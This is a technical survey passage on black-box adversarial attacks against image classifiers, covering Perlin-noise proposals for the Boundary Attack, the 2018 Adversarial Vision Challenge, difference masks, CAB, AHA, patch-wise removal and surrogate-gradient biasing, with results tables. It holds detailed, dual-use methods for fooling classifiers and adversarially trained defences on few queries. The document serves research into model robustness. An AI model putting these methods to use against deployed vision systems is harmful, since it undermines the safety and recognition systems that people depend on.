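A Perlin pattern starts from a coarse square grid laid over the image. The frequency setting F is the number of grid cells along each side, so in an image L pixels wide, the pixel in column c has the grid coordinate x = Fc/L. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, write out the rest of the construction, which has four steps:

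1. Shuffle the numbers 0 to 255 and store them in a table Q.
2. For each grid point (i, j), look up the entry Q[Q[i] + j], wrapping around at the end of the table. The entry selects a vector gᵢⱼ of length 1 from a list of directions.
3. For each pixel (x, y), find the four corners of its cell. At each corner, take the dot product of gᵢⱼ with the offset (x − i, y − j) from the corner to the pixel. The result is positive on the side the vector points to and negative on the other.
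4. Blend the four results into one value, using the weight s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³ along each axis, where t is the pixel's position within the cell, from 0 to 1.

The weight s rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so neighbouring cells join without a visible seam.

Brunner and colleagues replace the Gaussian numbers at the start of the orthogonal step with this pattern and leave the rest of the step unchanged. They shuffle the table again for every proposal. They set F to 5 for images of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20 for images of 299 by 299, which makes the cells about 13 and 15 pixels wide, respectively. Their formula describes a two-dimensional pattern, so an implementation for colour images must either draw one pattern per channel or use the same one for all three. Sharing a pattern would limit the proposals to changes in brightness.

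### Fine detail is present but the walk cannot control it

The cosine method removes all frequencies above its limit, while the energy of Perlin noise declines smoothly towards finer waves. The average spectrum can be calculated from the four steps by treating the grid vectors as independent (this calculation and the dimension counts below are not in the papers). It peaks where a half-wave is about as wide as a grid cell. With F = 20 on a 299-pixel image, about 96% of the energy lies in the coarsest eighth of the cosine frequencies along each axis, compared with 1.6% for pixel noise. At higher frequencies, the energy falls with roughly the eighth power of the frequency along an axis, so waves twice as fine have about 1/256 of the energy. The very coarsest waves are also weak, unlike in cosine sampling.

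Even a long walk can't reach every fine change, although no frequency is missing, because the grid stays in the same place. The value at a pixel is a weighted sum of the components of the grid vectors, and the weights depend only on where the pixel sits in its cell. With F = 20 there are 21 × 21 grid points with two components each, so every pattern the generator can produce lies in a subspace of at most 882 dimensions per channel, out of 89,401. Cosine sampling at r = 1/8 has 1,444 dimensions per channel on the same image, so Perlin noise is more restrictive in this respect. At F = 5 on a 64-pixel image, the limit is 72 dimensions out of 4,096.

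The fine waves come in fixed proportion to the coarse ones, so the attack cannot adjust them separately. This is clearest at the grid points, where the offset is zero and the noise is therefore zero in every draw.

Perlin sampling thus shares the main drawback of a cosine band, which is that the smallest perturbation it can reach may be much larger than the smallest one overall. Shifting the grid by a random amount for each proposal would in principle remove this limit, but the walk would move very slowly in the newly available directions because the fine waves carry so little energy.

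### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The competition was the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which pitted attacks against classifiers that other teams had hardened. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules. An attack could make 1,000 queries per image and received only the label in return. The classifiers had to be deterministic and classify each image independently, which prevented them from using an attacker's earlier queries. The images followed Tiny ImageNet, a scaled-down version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each was 64 by 64 pixels, so d is 12,288.

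An attack's score was its median ℓ2 distance over all images and the five best defended models at the time, with 200 images in the regular evaluations and 500 in the final one. If an attack found nothing for an image, the organisers used the distance to a uniform grey image. Failures therefore counted against the attack, whereas the medians of Guo and colleagues cover only successful runs. Bethge Lab, the organisers' group in Tübingen, states in its notes for participants that the distances are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

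The defences were strong for their time. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), a later account of the results, reports that 352 people took part in the defence track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted one. All three winning defences relied on adversarial training, and the first two combined three networks each. Brunner and colleagues learned from other participants that at least the top three defences used no denoisers. They had chosen smooth noise to get past filters, but the challenge tested it mostly against networks without filters.

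### Random guessing around the original image

Before running a walk, Brunner and colleagues tried a cruder attack. They picked random points on a sphere around the original image, queried the model, and used binary search to shrink the sphere whenever a point was adversarial. After 1,000 queries, the median distance was 11.15 with Gaussian noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, a 62% reduction. They had meant this as a dummy submission, but it made the top ten of the untargeted track.

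On the 0–255 brightness scale, the Gaussian attack changed a typical pixel value by 26 levels and the Perlin attack by 10. The Perlin result has an MSE of 0.0015, which is still above the limit of 0.001 that Guo and colleagues use, though the two figures come from very different images and models.

This experiment gives an unusually direct estimate of the sampling gain, G. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a random direction is inversely proportional to that direction's component along the normal, so the best of 1,000 guesses should be G times closer. The ratio of the two medians gives a G of 2.6. In a tuned walk, this gain would cut the number of queries by a factor of G², or almost 7.

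That estimate holds for normals near the original image. It also assumes that the two kinds of noise have similarly shaped distributions along the normal, and that the boundary stays flat out to a distance of 11. Gaussian noise must be much larger than Perlin noise to cause an error, so curvature in the boundary affects the two medians differently.

### The targeted walk

For the targeted track, Brunner and colleagues took their starting images from the Tiny ImageNet training set. After 1,000 queries, the median distance was 20.2 for the unbiased walk and 15.1, or 25% less, for the walk with Perlin proposals. The second-place entry also used gradients from a surrogate model. In one example, the goal was to have a photograph of a fire salamander classified as a sulphur butterfly. The unbiased walk reached a distance of 9.4, with the butterfly still clearly visible, and the Perlin walk reached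 7.5.

The flat-boundary formula for a tuned walk gives a lower limit on how many queries the prior saves, which the distances reached after equal numbers of queries do not show directly. While the perturbation is still far above its minimum, the number of queries needed to reach a distance D from a distant start is proportional to 1/D². The unbiased walk would therefore need about 1.8 times as many queries to get from its start to 15.1, and the factor is larger if the start was not much further away than 20.2. The corresponding gain is at least 1.3. These estimates are rough because they treat the two medians as if they belonged to one typical image.

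The improvement may be so much smaller than in the guessing experiment partly because of the starting image. The difference between a butterfly and a salamander contains a lot of fine detail, which a walk with smooth proposals removes only slowly, as in the cosine attack. With δ = 0.05, the value that Brunner and colleagues later used on ImageNet, the fine part takes about 550 accepted steps to halve relative to the whole, so more than half of the 1,000 queries would have to succeed. The guessing attack starts from the original image and has no such detail to remove. The targeted task is also harder, because a pattern that disrupts a classifier in a general way may move it away from the correct label without bringing it any closer to "sulphur butterfly".

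### Perlin noise against cosine waves

An earlier version of the paper by Brunner and colleagues compares the two kinds of smooth noise in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier. After 4,000 queries, the unbiased walk had succeeded on 53% of the images, the walk with cosine sampling on 70% and the walk with Perlin noise on 69%. The one-point difference between cosine sampling and Perlin noise would be well within sampling error even with 1,000 test images.

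One generator draws its coefficients independently and cuts them off sharply, while the other ties them together through a grid. Their equal performance suggests that smoothness accounts for most of the improvement and that the exact shape of the spectrum matters little at this budget. Their results might differ in a longer run, because the subspaces have different sizes and each limits how far the distance can fall. The success rates also don't show how many queries either method saves, since that would require knowing how many queries the unbiased walk needs to reach 70%.

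In the published version, Brunner and colleagues report that the 50 consecutive failures that trigger a reset of the step sizes occurred often in the unbiased walk but very seldom with Perlin noise. This supports the idea that Perlin proposals succeed more often. The flat-boundary model predicts such a contrast even for a modest gain. At an angle of 85° and with their initial step sizes, an unbiased walk has a 92% chance of failing 50 times in a row, compared with 3% for a walk with a gain of 2. Shrinking the steps after failures should narrow the difference somewhat. In their later ImageNet tests, Perlin noise also helped more than either of the other two priors they tried.

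### Single patterns that fool a classifier on many images

Co and colleagues used Perlin noise without the Boundary Attack's random walk. They tested whether one fixed pattern, added to thousands of photographs, would make a network misclassify most of them. Such a pattern is called a universal adversarial perturbation, and earlier methods for making one needed access to the network's internals or to a substitute network.

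Their generator extends the basic construction by adding together as many as four copies of the noise, called octaves, each with cells half the size of the one before. It then passes the sum p through sin(2πφp), which turns gentle slopes into stripes; a larger φ gives thinner stripes. They drew 1,000 patterns with random settings, limited the change in each pixel value to 16 levels out of 255, and added the patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they used 10,000 patterns in which every pixel value independently went up or down by the full 16 levels.

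The table gives the percentage of images that each network got wrong. The single Perlin pattern is the same throughout and was the most effective of the 1,000 on Inception v3.

| Network | No noise | Any of 10,000 pixel-noise patterns | One Perlin pattern | Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4 | 57.1 | 86.7 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 55.7 | 77.4 | 96.3 |
| Inception v3 | 22.3 | 46.8 | 73.2 | 93.6 |
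| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1 | 38.7 | 58.2 | 87.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1 | 37.5 | 45.9 | 79.4 |

The percentages include images that the networks misclassify anyway, as the column without noise shows. Even so, one Perlin pattern caused more errors on every network than pixel noise did, even when the best of 10,000 pixel-noise patterns was chosen separately for each image. The median Perlin pattern was also more effective than the median pixel-noise pattern, fooling Inception v3 on 57.7% of the images, compared with 27.0%.

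Random Perlin patterns eventually fooled Inception v3 on 91.6% of the images it had classified correctly, after an expected 36 queries each. This attack uses only the predicted label. A version that also used the network's confidence scores to choose the settings averaged 7 queries. A Boundary Attack needs thousands of queries but produces a much smaller perturbation. Changing every pixel value by 16 levels gives an MSE of 0.0039, about four times the limit of Guo and colleagues, and the Perlin attack does nothing to reduce it.

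Co and colleagues attribute the effect to the early layers of convolutional networks. Networks trained on photographs learn first-layer filters for stripes and blobs of colour, which resemble simple procedural textures. Universal perturbations that other researchers had computed from the early layers also looked similar. A pattern that activates many of these filters at once would disrupt the later layers that rely on them, whatever the photograph shows. The wrong labels fit this account. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, no single wrong label covered more than 10% of the images, although "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain" appeared unusually often. If most patterns push images away from the right label without pushing them towards a particular wrong one, it makes sense that Perlin noise helped much more in untargeted guessing than in the targeted walk.

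The explanation is not specific to low frequencies, and the evidence on frequency is mixed. Perlin patterns with thinner stripes tended to fool the four networks without adversarial training on more images, but coarser patterns did better against the adversarially trained one. Gabor noise, which scatters small striped patches over the image, worked better with wider stripes on all five networks. The effect was clearest on the adversarially trained network, where the correlation between stripe width and success reached 0.90. Like Sharma and colleagues, Co and colleagues suspect that adversarial training leaves networks vulnerable at low frequencies, in this case because the network was trained mostly on fine perturbations. That would help explain the results in the challenge, where the leading defences also used adversarial training, but it gives less support to coarse sampling against ordinary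 networks. Still, the striped patterns are a different distribution from the plain Perlin noise used in the walk, and the sine function restores much of the fine detail that smooth interpolation leaves out.

After Co and colleagues retrained Inception v3 with a median filter in front, the average success rates of these patterns fell only moderately, by 13 to 17 percentage points for Perlin noise and by 7 to 11 for Gabor noise. The small family of patterns also limited the gain from extra queries. Raising the budget of the score-based version from 100 to 1,000 queries lifted its success rate only from 91.6% to 92.8%, while a competing attack that searched a much larger space reached 96.9% with 10,000 queries.

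Later work has mostly kept to fixed patterns. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports procedural patterns that outperform the Perlin attack of Co and colleagues. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses Perlin noise to test a defence for object detectors, but adds only the sign of the noise at each pixel. This turns soft slopes into hard edges, so the result is again very different from the smooth proposals of the walk. There appear to be no published tests of Perlin proposals on vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and compare the patches with one another, so an explanation based on convolution filters gives little basis for predicting how much Perlin proposals would improve the attack on them.

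## Region masks and sampling shaped by the attack's own history

Cosine waves and Perlin noise make the walk's proposals smooth but spread the noise evenly over the image. Brunner and colleagues therefore added a mask that directs the noise to places where the current and original images still differ, so that later steps have less to undo. Later attacks also use the record of earlier queries, or remove noise from whole regions before the walk begins.

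### The difference mask

At every step, the attack computes the absolute difference between the current image z and the original x for each pixel value, M = |z − x|. It draws an orthogonal proposal as usual, multiplies each value by the corresponding value of M, and rescales the result to the proposal's former length. Computing M requires no queries, because the attacker has both images.

The two grey four-pixel images below are 30 apart, so with δ = 0.1 a sideways move has length 3. In this example, the attack draws the proposal (2, 2, −1, 0)/3, which is at right angles to the source direction.

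| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 60 | 120 | 90 | 200 |
| Current image | 60 | 130 | 110 | 180 |
| Mask | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Move without the mask | +2 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Move with the mask | 0 | +2.1 | −2.1 | 0 |

Pixel 1 already matches the original, so the mask keeps it fixed and applies the whole move to pixels 2 and 3. The masked move also shortens the distance from 30 to 29.4, because multiplying by the mask tilts the proposal out of the sideways plane. In an image with hundreds of thousands of values, this tilt almost averages out.

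Whether the mask saves queries depends on the boundary normal. By the gain formula for masks, G² is 1.8 in this example if the normal is split equally between pixels 3 and 4. If the normal lies entirely in pixel 1, G is zero and the walk is stuck, because no masked proposal moves along the normal. A real attack would have this problem if, for example, both photographs showed the same stretch of water and the classifier relied heavily on the water.

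Used alone and exactly as published, the mask also lets the walk enlarge or shrink the differences it started with but practically never reverse their signs, a restriction that Brunner and colleagues do not discuss. Each value of the masked proposal is the current difference times a random number, so a value that agrees exactly with the original can never change again. After rescaling, a typical difference changes by a fraction δ of itself. With δ = 0.05, a difference can change sign only if its random number is more than 20 standard deviations from zero. If the starting signs are right for components that make up half of the normal's squared length, the smallest perturbation the walk can reach on a flat boundary is √2 times the smallest overall.

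The mask's benefit varied in the published examples. Brunner and colleagues found it especially effective when the attack had to make the classifier see a Chesapeake Bay retriever in a photograph of a snow plough, where the starting photograph had a similar background. In another example, the classifier had to label a goose as a lipstick. The mask alone left a distance of 42.7 after 15,000 queries, compared with 42.4 for the unbiased walk, and adding the mask to a surrogate gradient made the result slightly worse. With Perlin noise proposals, however, the same mask reduced the distance from 34.9 to 12.4, so the differences between the two pictures did contain useful information about location. Over 1,000 images, the mask alone raised the success rate from 33% to 44%.

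Brunner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also build a mask from the most salient features of the target class, but they did not test this.

### The current noise as a map of sensitivity

Shi, Han and Tian (2020), in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, arrived at almost the same mask by a different argument. They treat the current noise, p = z − x, as a measure of how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel. Their Customized Adversarial Boundary attack (CAB) draws its proposals from

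η ∼ N(μ, diag(p²)), with μ = −(η₁ + … + η_K)/K,

where η₁ to η_K are the proposals that have failed since the last success. The standard deviation at each pixel value is |p|, which gives the same spread as multiplying ordinary Gaussian noise by the difference mask. The mean μ steers new proposals away from recent failures. After a success, CAB empties the list of failures and multiplies both step sizes by 0.99. In each step it changes only the 20% of pixel values with the largest current noise.

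To justify the variance, Shi and colleagues argue that a step reduces the distance most, on average, when the standard deviation at each pixel is proportional to the noise there. Their proof shows that the best direction points straight back to the original, then matches the spread of the proposals to that direction value by value. It does not show that this spread is the best one. In their illustration, the noise has two values, 3 and 1. With equal spreads, 64% of a proposal's length lies along the line to the original on average. The recommended ratio of 3 to 1 raises this to 80%, but putting all the variance on the first value would raise it to 95%. The argument also leaves out whether the image stays adversarial after a step, and most steps fail because it does not.

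The effect is small on a large image. If the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image is roughly Gaussian, a proposal with δ = 0.1 typically moves the image along the line to the original only a seventh as far as a source step with ε = 0.003. Any sizeable benefit must therefore come from putting the noise where the classifier is sensitive.

How well the current noise indicates those places depends on the stage of the walk. Suppose that the boundary is flat, that the whole normal lies in one half of the image, and that the useless part of the perturbation is spread evenly over both halves. A mask proportional to the noise then has a gain of

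G² = 1 + ¾ sin² 2θ,

where θ is the angle between the normal and the perturbation (this calculation is not in the paper). At 85° G² is only 1.02, because almost all the noise is useless and its location means nothing. At 60°, when the perturbation is twice the smallest possible, G² is 1.56. It falls back to 1.09 at 10°, where the only thing left to remove is the evenly spread remainder. A starting photograph can provide better information than this, since its differences from the original may already follow the objects in the two pictures.

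Shi and colleagues mostly gave the walk a good start by taking its first image from *Curls & Whey* (2019), an attack that searches both up and down the gradient of a surrogate model to find perturbations that transfer to another network. Every walk then had 300 queries to reduce the noise. The target networks included ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 for Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet-101 and VGG-19 for ImageNet. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the walk started from the original images plus uniform noise.

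The table gives median ℓ2 distances, averaged for the first two data sets over the twelve published pairings of a surrogate with a different target network. The biased Boundary Attack used Perlin noise and a surrogate gradient, and the evolutionary attack adapts the covariance of its proposals after successes.

| | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 1.17 | 4.36 | 5.87 | 8.43 |
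| Boundary Attack | 0.94 | 3.98 | 4.15 | 6.69 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 0.84 | 3.55 | 4.06 | 6.41 |
| Evolutionary attack | 0.76 | 3.20 | 3.45 | 5.81 |
| CAB | 0.66 | 3.02 | 3.16 | 5.41 |

CAB's final distance was 19 to 29% below that of the plain Boundary Attack and 15 to 22% below that of the biased one. All the attacks started from the same images, so the starting images do not explain these differences. The ImageNet distances are so small because the attacks started close to the original images. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the average starting distance is already about a third of the distance at which Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful. The ImageNet experiment therefore compares how well the attacks refine an already good adversarial image, not how well they approach the original from a different photograph.

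When the surrogate was the target network itself, the starting noise was less than a tenth as large, and the plain Boundary Attack did slightly better than CAB on all four ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues conclude that sampling all pixels equally suits very small noise. The formula above is consistent with this, since the gain disappears as θ approaches zero.

An ablation on Tiny ImageNet suggests that most of CAB's advantage comes from location. The variance rule alone reduced the median distance from 0.496 to 0.314. Combining it with the failed proposals gave 0.304, combining it with the step-size schedule gave 0.293, and using all three gave 0.269. The ablation omits the plain walk, which would also have removed some of the noise. In the most similar run of the main comparison, which started at 0.510, the plain walk reached 0.384.

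Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) extended their CAB attack into CISA in a journal paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack with Customized Iteration and Sampling*. CISA first searches for an intermediate adversarial image by moving in both directions along a surrogate model's gradients, with a step size based on the estimated distance to the boundary. It then samples according to each pixel's sensitivity to noise, as CAB does, but with a looser rule for moving from one image to the next. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, CISA also uses previous queries to adjust its step sizes and variance. Its performance therefore reflects a better starting image, per-pixel sampling and the use of previous queries, and comparing final distances alone could not separate their effects.

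### What successes and failures reveal

A variance can favour one region over another, but it cannot distinguish brightening a pixel from darkening it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, therefore keep the variance fixed and put the whole history into the mean. Their attack, AHA, draws η from N(μ, I) and updates μ after every query:

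- after a success, μ ← (1 − γ)μ + γη;
- after a failure, μ ← (1 − γ)μ − γη.

With γ set to 0.01, older queries gradually lose influence. The rule assumes that the boundary is nearly flat, so a direction that recently worked should work again, and the opposite of a failed direction is more likely to work than a random one.

The flat-boundary model gives a rough estimate, not found in the papers, of how much such a record can help. Suppose the step sizes let 12% of unbiased proposals succeed, the best rate for a tuned walk. The average success then lies 1.66 standard deviations along the normal in the right direction, and the average failure lies 0.23 in the wrong one. Each success carries about seven times as much information as a failure, but failures are about seven times as common, so both contribute equally to the mean. With AHA's rule, the success rate settles at about 21%. CAB's average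 of recent failures raises it from 12% to about 17% after eight failures. The benefit practically disappears when nearly every proposal fails. At the fixed step sizes for which only one unbiased proposal in 600 succeeds, a failure shifts the next draw by about 0.005 standard deviations.

AHA's experiments fit the idea that successful and failed queries are both informative. On ResNet-50, the mean distance was 7.47 when the attack learned only from successes, 6.95 when it learned only from failures, and 6.20 when it learned from both. Li and colleagues say learning from failures worked better than learning from successes because more than 70% of the queries failed.

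AHA also accepts any image that keeps the target label, even one further from the original, to avoid getting stuck. Every 30 queries it compares the actual reduction in distance with the expected one, and lengthens the source step if the two are close. It draws its noise in a space with 1/16 of the image's dimensions and enlarges the pattern to full size by interpolating between neighbouring values. This makes the noise smooth, much like noise from the low-frequency priors in the previous chapters.

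Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs with 20,000 queries each. The biased Boundary Attack in their comparison used Perlin noise and the difference mask but no surrogate model. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance, and the last column gives AHA's result without the interpolation.

| Network | Biased Boundary Attack | Evolutionary attack | AHA | AHA with pixel noise |
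|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | 13.2 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 22.2 |

AHA came within an MSE of 0.001 on 91 to 96% of the pairs, compared with 57 to 70% for the biased Boundary Attack. On two face-recognition networks, its mean distance was 38% and 43% smaller.

Much of this lead comes from using smooth noise. With pixel noise, AHA was only 18% better than the biased Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 and was 9% worse on Inception-v3. Filtering the pixel noise with a DCT worked about as well as interpolating it, which again suggests that the exact smoothing method matters little. The query budget also puts the biased attack at a disadvantage. In Li and colleagues' curves, it does well early on, but AHA pulls ahead after nearly 10,000 queries. Brunner and colleagues warn that their step-size rule wastes queries beyond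 10,000.

The comparison includes neither the plain Boundary Attack nor a version of AHA without a history, so it does not measure how much the history contributes. The evolutionary attack is probably the closest to such a control, because it also interpolates its noise. When AHA used the same kind of step-size rule as the evolutionary attack, its mean distance on ResNet-50 was 6.64, compared with 8.24 for the evolutionary attack. The remaining 19% difference includes the effects of learning a mean instead of a variance and of accepting new images more permissively.

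### Removing noise before the walk begins

An untargeted attack usually starts by adding random noise to the original image until the label changes. Much of that noise may be unnecessary. In *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2021) measured how much of it they could remove from one square patch at a time. They define a patch's noise sensitivity as the smallest factor they can multiply its noise by while the image stays misclassified. A sensitivity of 0 means they can remove all the patch's noise, and 1 means any reduction restores the correct label. On a small vision transformer, many patches scored 0.

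Shi and colleagues explain this by how a transformer converts separate squares of an image, often 16 or 32 pixels wide, into lists of numbers before comparing them. Noise in a single square therefore has a limited effect on the result, and some squares matter much more than others. A convolutional network instead passes its filters over overlapping regions. Transformers also rely less on low-level features, according to earlier work that Shi and colleagues cite, so the starting noise has to be larger.

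The Boundary Attack handles such an image badly. Its source step shrinks the noise everywhere at the same rate, so the most sensitive patches soon restore the correct label and the step fails, although other patches could lose all their noise. Patch-wise adversarial removal (PAR) clears those other patches first. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches 56 pixels wide and measure the ℓ2 size of the noise in each.
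2. Restore the original pixels in the patch with the most noise and query the classifier.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the change. Otherwise put the noise back and mark the patch as sensitive.
4. Continue with the next noisiest patch. When none remain, halve the patch width and start again with all patches that still contain noise, stopping after a width of 7.

No step of the procedure is random. It took about 200 queries on VGG-19 and 250 on a small transformer, after which another attack could continue from the result. Starting with patches 14 pixels wide took more than 400 queries and led to a slightly larger final distance.

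The table gives median ℓ2 distances on ImageNet without and with PAR. In the combined attacks, the queries used for PAR count towards the total.

| Target network | Starting noise | PAR alone | Boundary Attack | Biased Boundary Attack | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 58.6 | 9.2 | 16.3 → 7.3 | 9.0 → 4.9 | 11.2 → 4.7 |
| VGG-19 | 34.8 | 6.3 | 9.0 → 4.8 | 5.4 → 3.3 | 4.0 → 2.5 |
| Small transformer, 16-pixel squares | 96.3 | 15.1 | 21.5 → 11.1 | 13.9 → 8.8 | 18.7 → 6.2 |
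| Base transformer, 32-pixel squares | 97.8 | 15.9 | 21.4 → 13.8 | 11.8 → 10.2 | 19.4 → 8.9 |

PAR alone beat the plain Boundary Attack on all four networks. Walks run after PAR gain from a better starting image, although PAR finds that image by using both location and the outcomes of its own queries. In a separate test with 1,000 queries, 60 queries of PAR removed slightly more noise than 950 queries of the Boundary Attack. The first queries have the easiest noise to remove, so comparing the published rates per query, 0.673 for PAR and 0.040 for the Boundary Attack, exaggerates the difference.

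PAR reduced the Boundary Attack's median distance by 46 to 55% on the four convolutional networks and by 36 to 50% on eight transformers and hybrids, so the results do not support the idea that it is especially useful against transformers. Transformers need more starting noise, but the share that PAR removes is no larger. Heat maps show more variation between patches in a hybrid network than in ResNet-101, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of why transformers are hard to attack. Perhaps a random starting image contains enough unnecessary noise for PAR to work well on any classifier.

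The results with PAR also show how much CAB depends on its starting point. When started from random noise, CAB did worse than the biased Boundary Attack on three of the four networks in the table. It had beaten that attack in the earlier ImageNet tests, but those began with surrogate perturbations. On the small transformer, CAB's mean distance was 44.9, larger than the plain walk's 36.5. After PAR, CAB had the lowest median on all four networks. Random noise contains hardly any information about location, as the calculation for θ = 85° suggests, whereas PAR leaves noise mainly in the patches that need it. CAB's variance is zero in the cleared patches, so it never puts noise back there, while a plain Gaussian proposal does so at every step.

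Shi and colleagues also tried a targeted attack on a hybrid transformer, starting from photographs of the target class. PAR reduced the median distance from 152 to 40, while the plain Boundary Attack reduced it to 53 and the biased one to 68. Shi and colleagues do not explain why the biased attack did worse than the plain one, although Brunner and colleagues measured a large improvement from biased sampling on Inception-v3.

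*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents a targeted attack that preserves the edges in the starting photograph. It detects the edges, blurs them into a soft mask, and moves the rest of the image towards the original. Swaminathan and Akgün reason that the early layers of a network respond to edges, so preserving the edges should help preserve the target label. Once this stops working, the attack moves small patches towards the original, choosing places where the two images still differ strongly. It fades each change towards the border of the patch to avoid creating new edges.

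Averaged over four networks, this attack needed 251 queries to reduce the starting distance by 60%, compared with 845 for AHA. The saving comes from where the attack samples, and it gives a later attack a better starting image. After 400 queries on ResNet-50, the median distance was 48.8, compared with 71.5 for AHA. This is still far from a convincing adversarial example, since Guo and colleagues set the limit for success at 12.27. Once progress slows, Swaminathan and Akgün therefore pass the image to an attack that estimates the boundary normal.

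## Gradients borrowed from a surrogate model

A difference mask sets where the walk adds noise, and a record of earlier queries gradually shows whether brightening or darkening a pixel helps. The attacker can get both kinds of information from a surrogate model, a classifier of their own, without querying the attacked classifier. This works because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture. Brunner and colleagues use the surrogate's gradient only to bias their random proposals. This bias helped a great deal with two of their surrogates and hardly at all with a third, although the flat-boundary calculation predicts that almost any surrogate should help.

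### From gradient to proposal

For each proposal, the attack goes through five steps:

1. It moves a copy of the current image slightly towards the original, to a point on the correctly classified side of the boundary.
2. At that point it computes the surrogate's gradient, the direction that raises the score of the target label fastest. In an untargeted attack, it takes the direction that moves the image away from the correct label.
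3. It removes the gradient's component along the source direction and scales the rest to length 1. The result is g.
4. It draws a random sideways direction η, also of length 1, and forms (1 − w)η + wg.
5. It rescales this mixture to length 1 and uses it as the proposal.

Step 1 avoids an uninformative gradient. When a classifier is already nearly certain of the target label, small pixel changes hardly affect its loss, so the gradient is close to zero. Step 3 is needed because the raw gradient usually points partly away from the original image, which would work against the source step.

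If an image has three values, the source direction lies along the first axis, and the surrogate's gradient is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), then removing the gradient's first component and rescaling gives g = (0, 1, 0). If the random direction is (0, 0.6, −0.8) and w is 0.5, the mixture is (0, 0.8, −0.4), which rescales to the proposal (0, 0.89, −0.45).

At w = 0 the surrogate has no influence. At w = 1 nothing is random, and the walk behaves much like projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that follows a gradient in many small steps, except that the gradient comes from the surrogate instead of the model under attack. At w = 0.5 the proposal lies about 45° from both g and η, because an image has hundreds of thousands of values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular.

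A bad surrogate slows the biased attack down, but it can defeat a pure transfer attack, which takes its whole direction from the surrogate. One team in the 2018 challenge, JeromeR, used a transfer attack with eleven surrogates and two gradient attacks on each, then searched for the target label along the 22 resulting lines from the original image. Brendel and colleagues report in their account of the competition that in many targeted cases none of the lines reached the target label, and the program returned a training photograph of the target class instead. The biased attack starts from such a photograph and keeps a random component, so it can still make progress when the surrogate is useless.

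### Three surrogates and their results

Brunner and colleagues' plain transfer attack reached the target on 9% of the ImageNet images. Even without any prior, their walk had a success rate of 33% after 15,000 queries, though a transfer attack needs hardly any queries.

In the published version of their paper, the surrogate was an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2, and its gradient added little. The table shows the ℓ2 distance for their three published examples after 15,000 queries, without and with the surrogate.

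| Original and target | No other prior | Mask | Perlin noise | Perlin noise and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow plough, Chesapeake Bay retriever | 27.1 → 21.7 | 13.2 → 12.4 | 20.4 → 17.9 | 8.8 → 8.3 |
| Goose, lipstick | 42.4 → 40.5 | 42.7 → 41.7 | 34.9 → 35.2 | 12.4 → 10.5 |
| Cello, black stork | 47.4 → 57.7 | 40.1 → 41.8 | 12.2 → 11.5 | 8.6 → 5.9 |

The gradient shortened the distance in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the median change was a 6% reduction. Used alone on the cello, it increased the distance by 22%. Only the first comparison crosses the success threshold of 25.89, so a success rate would not reflect most of these reductions and increases.

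The second version of the paper used an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. Targeted success after 15,000 queries rose from 40% without the gradient to 63% with it. The set-up was not identical to that of the published version, where the walk without the gradient succeeded on 33% of the images, but the gain of 23 percentage points is still much larger than the slight effect of the ordinary surrogate.

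For the 2018 challenge, Brunner and colleagues combined two baseline models that the organisers gave every participant, an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adding the models' gradients to the Perlin noise walk with w = 0.5 reduced the median distance after 1,000 queries from 15.1 to 9.5. In the fire salamander example, the walk ended at a distance of 4.4 instead of 7.5, and the starting image of a butterfly was almost invisible. By the rule that a tuned walk far from its minimum needs queries in proportion to 1/D², the walk with Perlin noise alone would have needed at least 2.5 times as many queries to reach 9.5.

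The entry took second place in the targeted track. The winning team, Petuum-CMU, ran a pure transfer attack, so the ranking doesn't show that a biased walk makes better use of a given surrogate, but it does suggest that the walk can work with a poorer one. Petuum-CMU and third-placed JeromeR had also entered two of the three best defences, and they trained their attack surrogates with the same methods. Brunner and colleagues had only the public baselines to use as surrogates. One of these, ResNet-18, made up half of their surrogate, but it probably had little effect against the second-best defence, which had been trained on adversarial examples made partly with that model.

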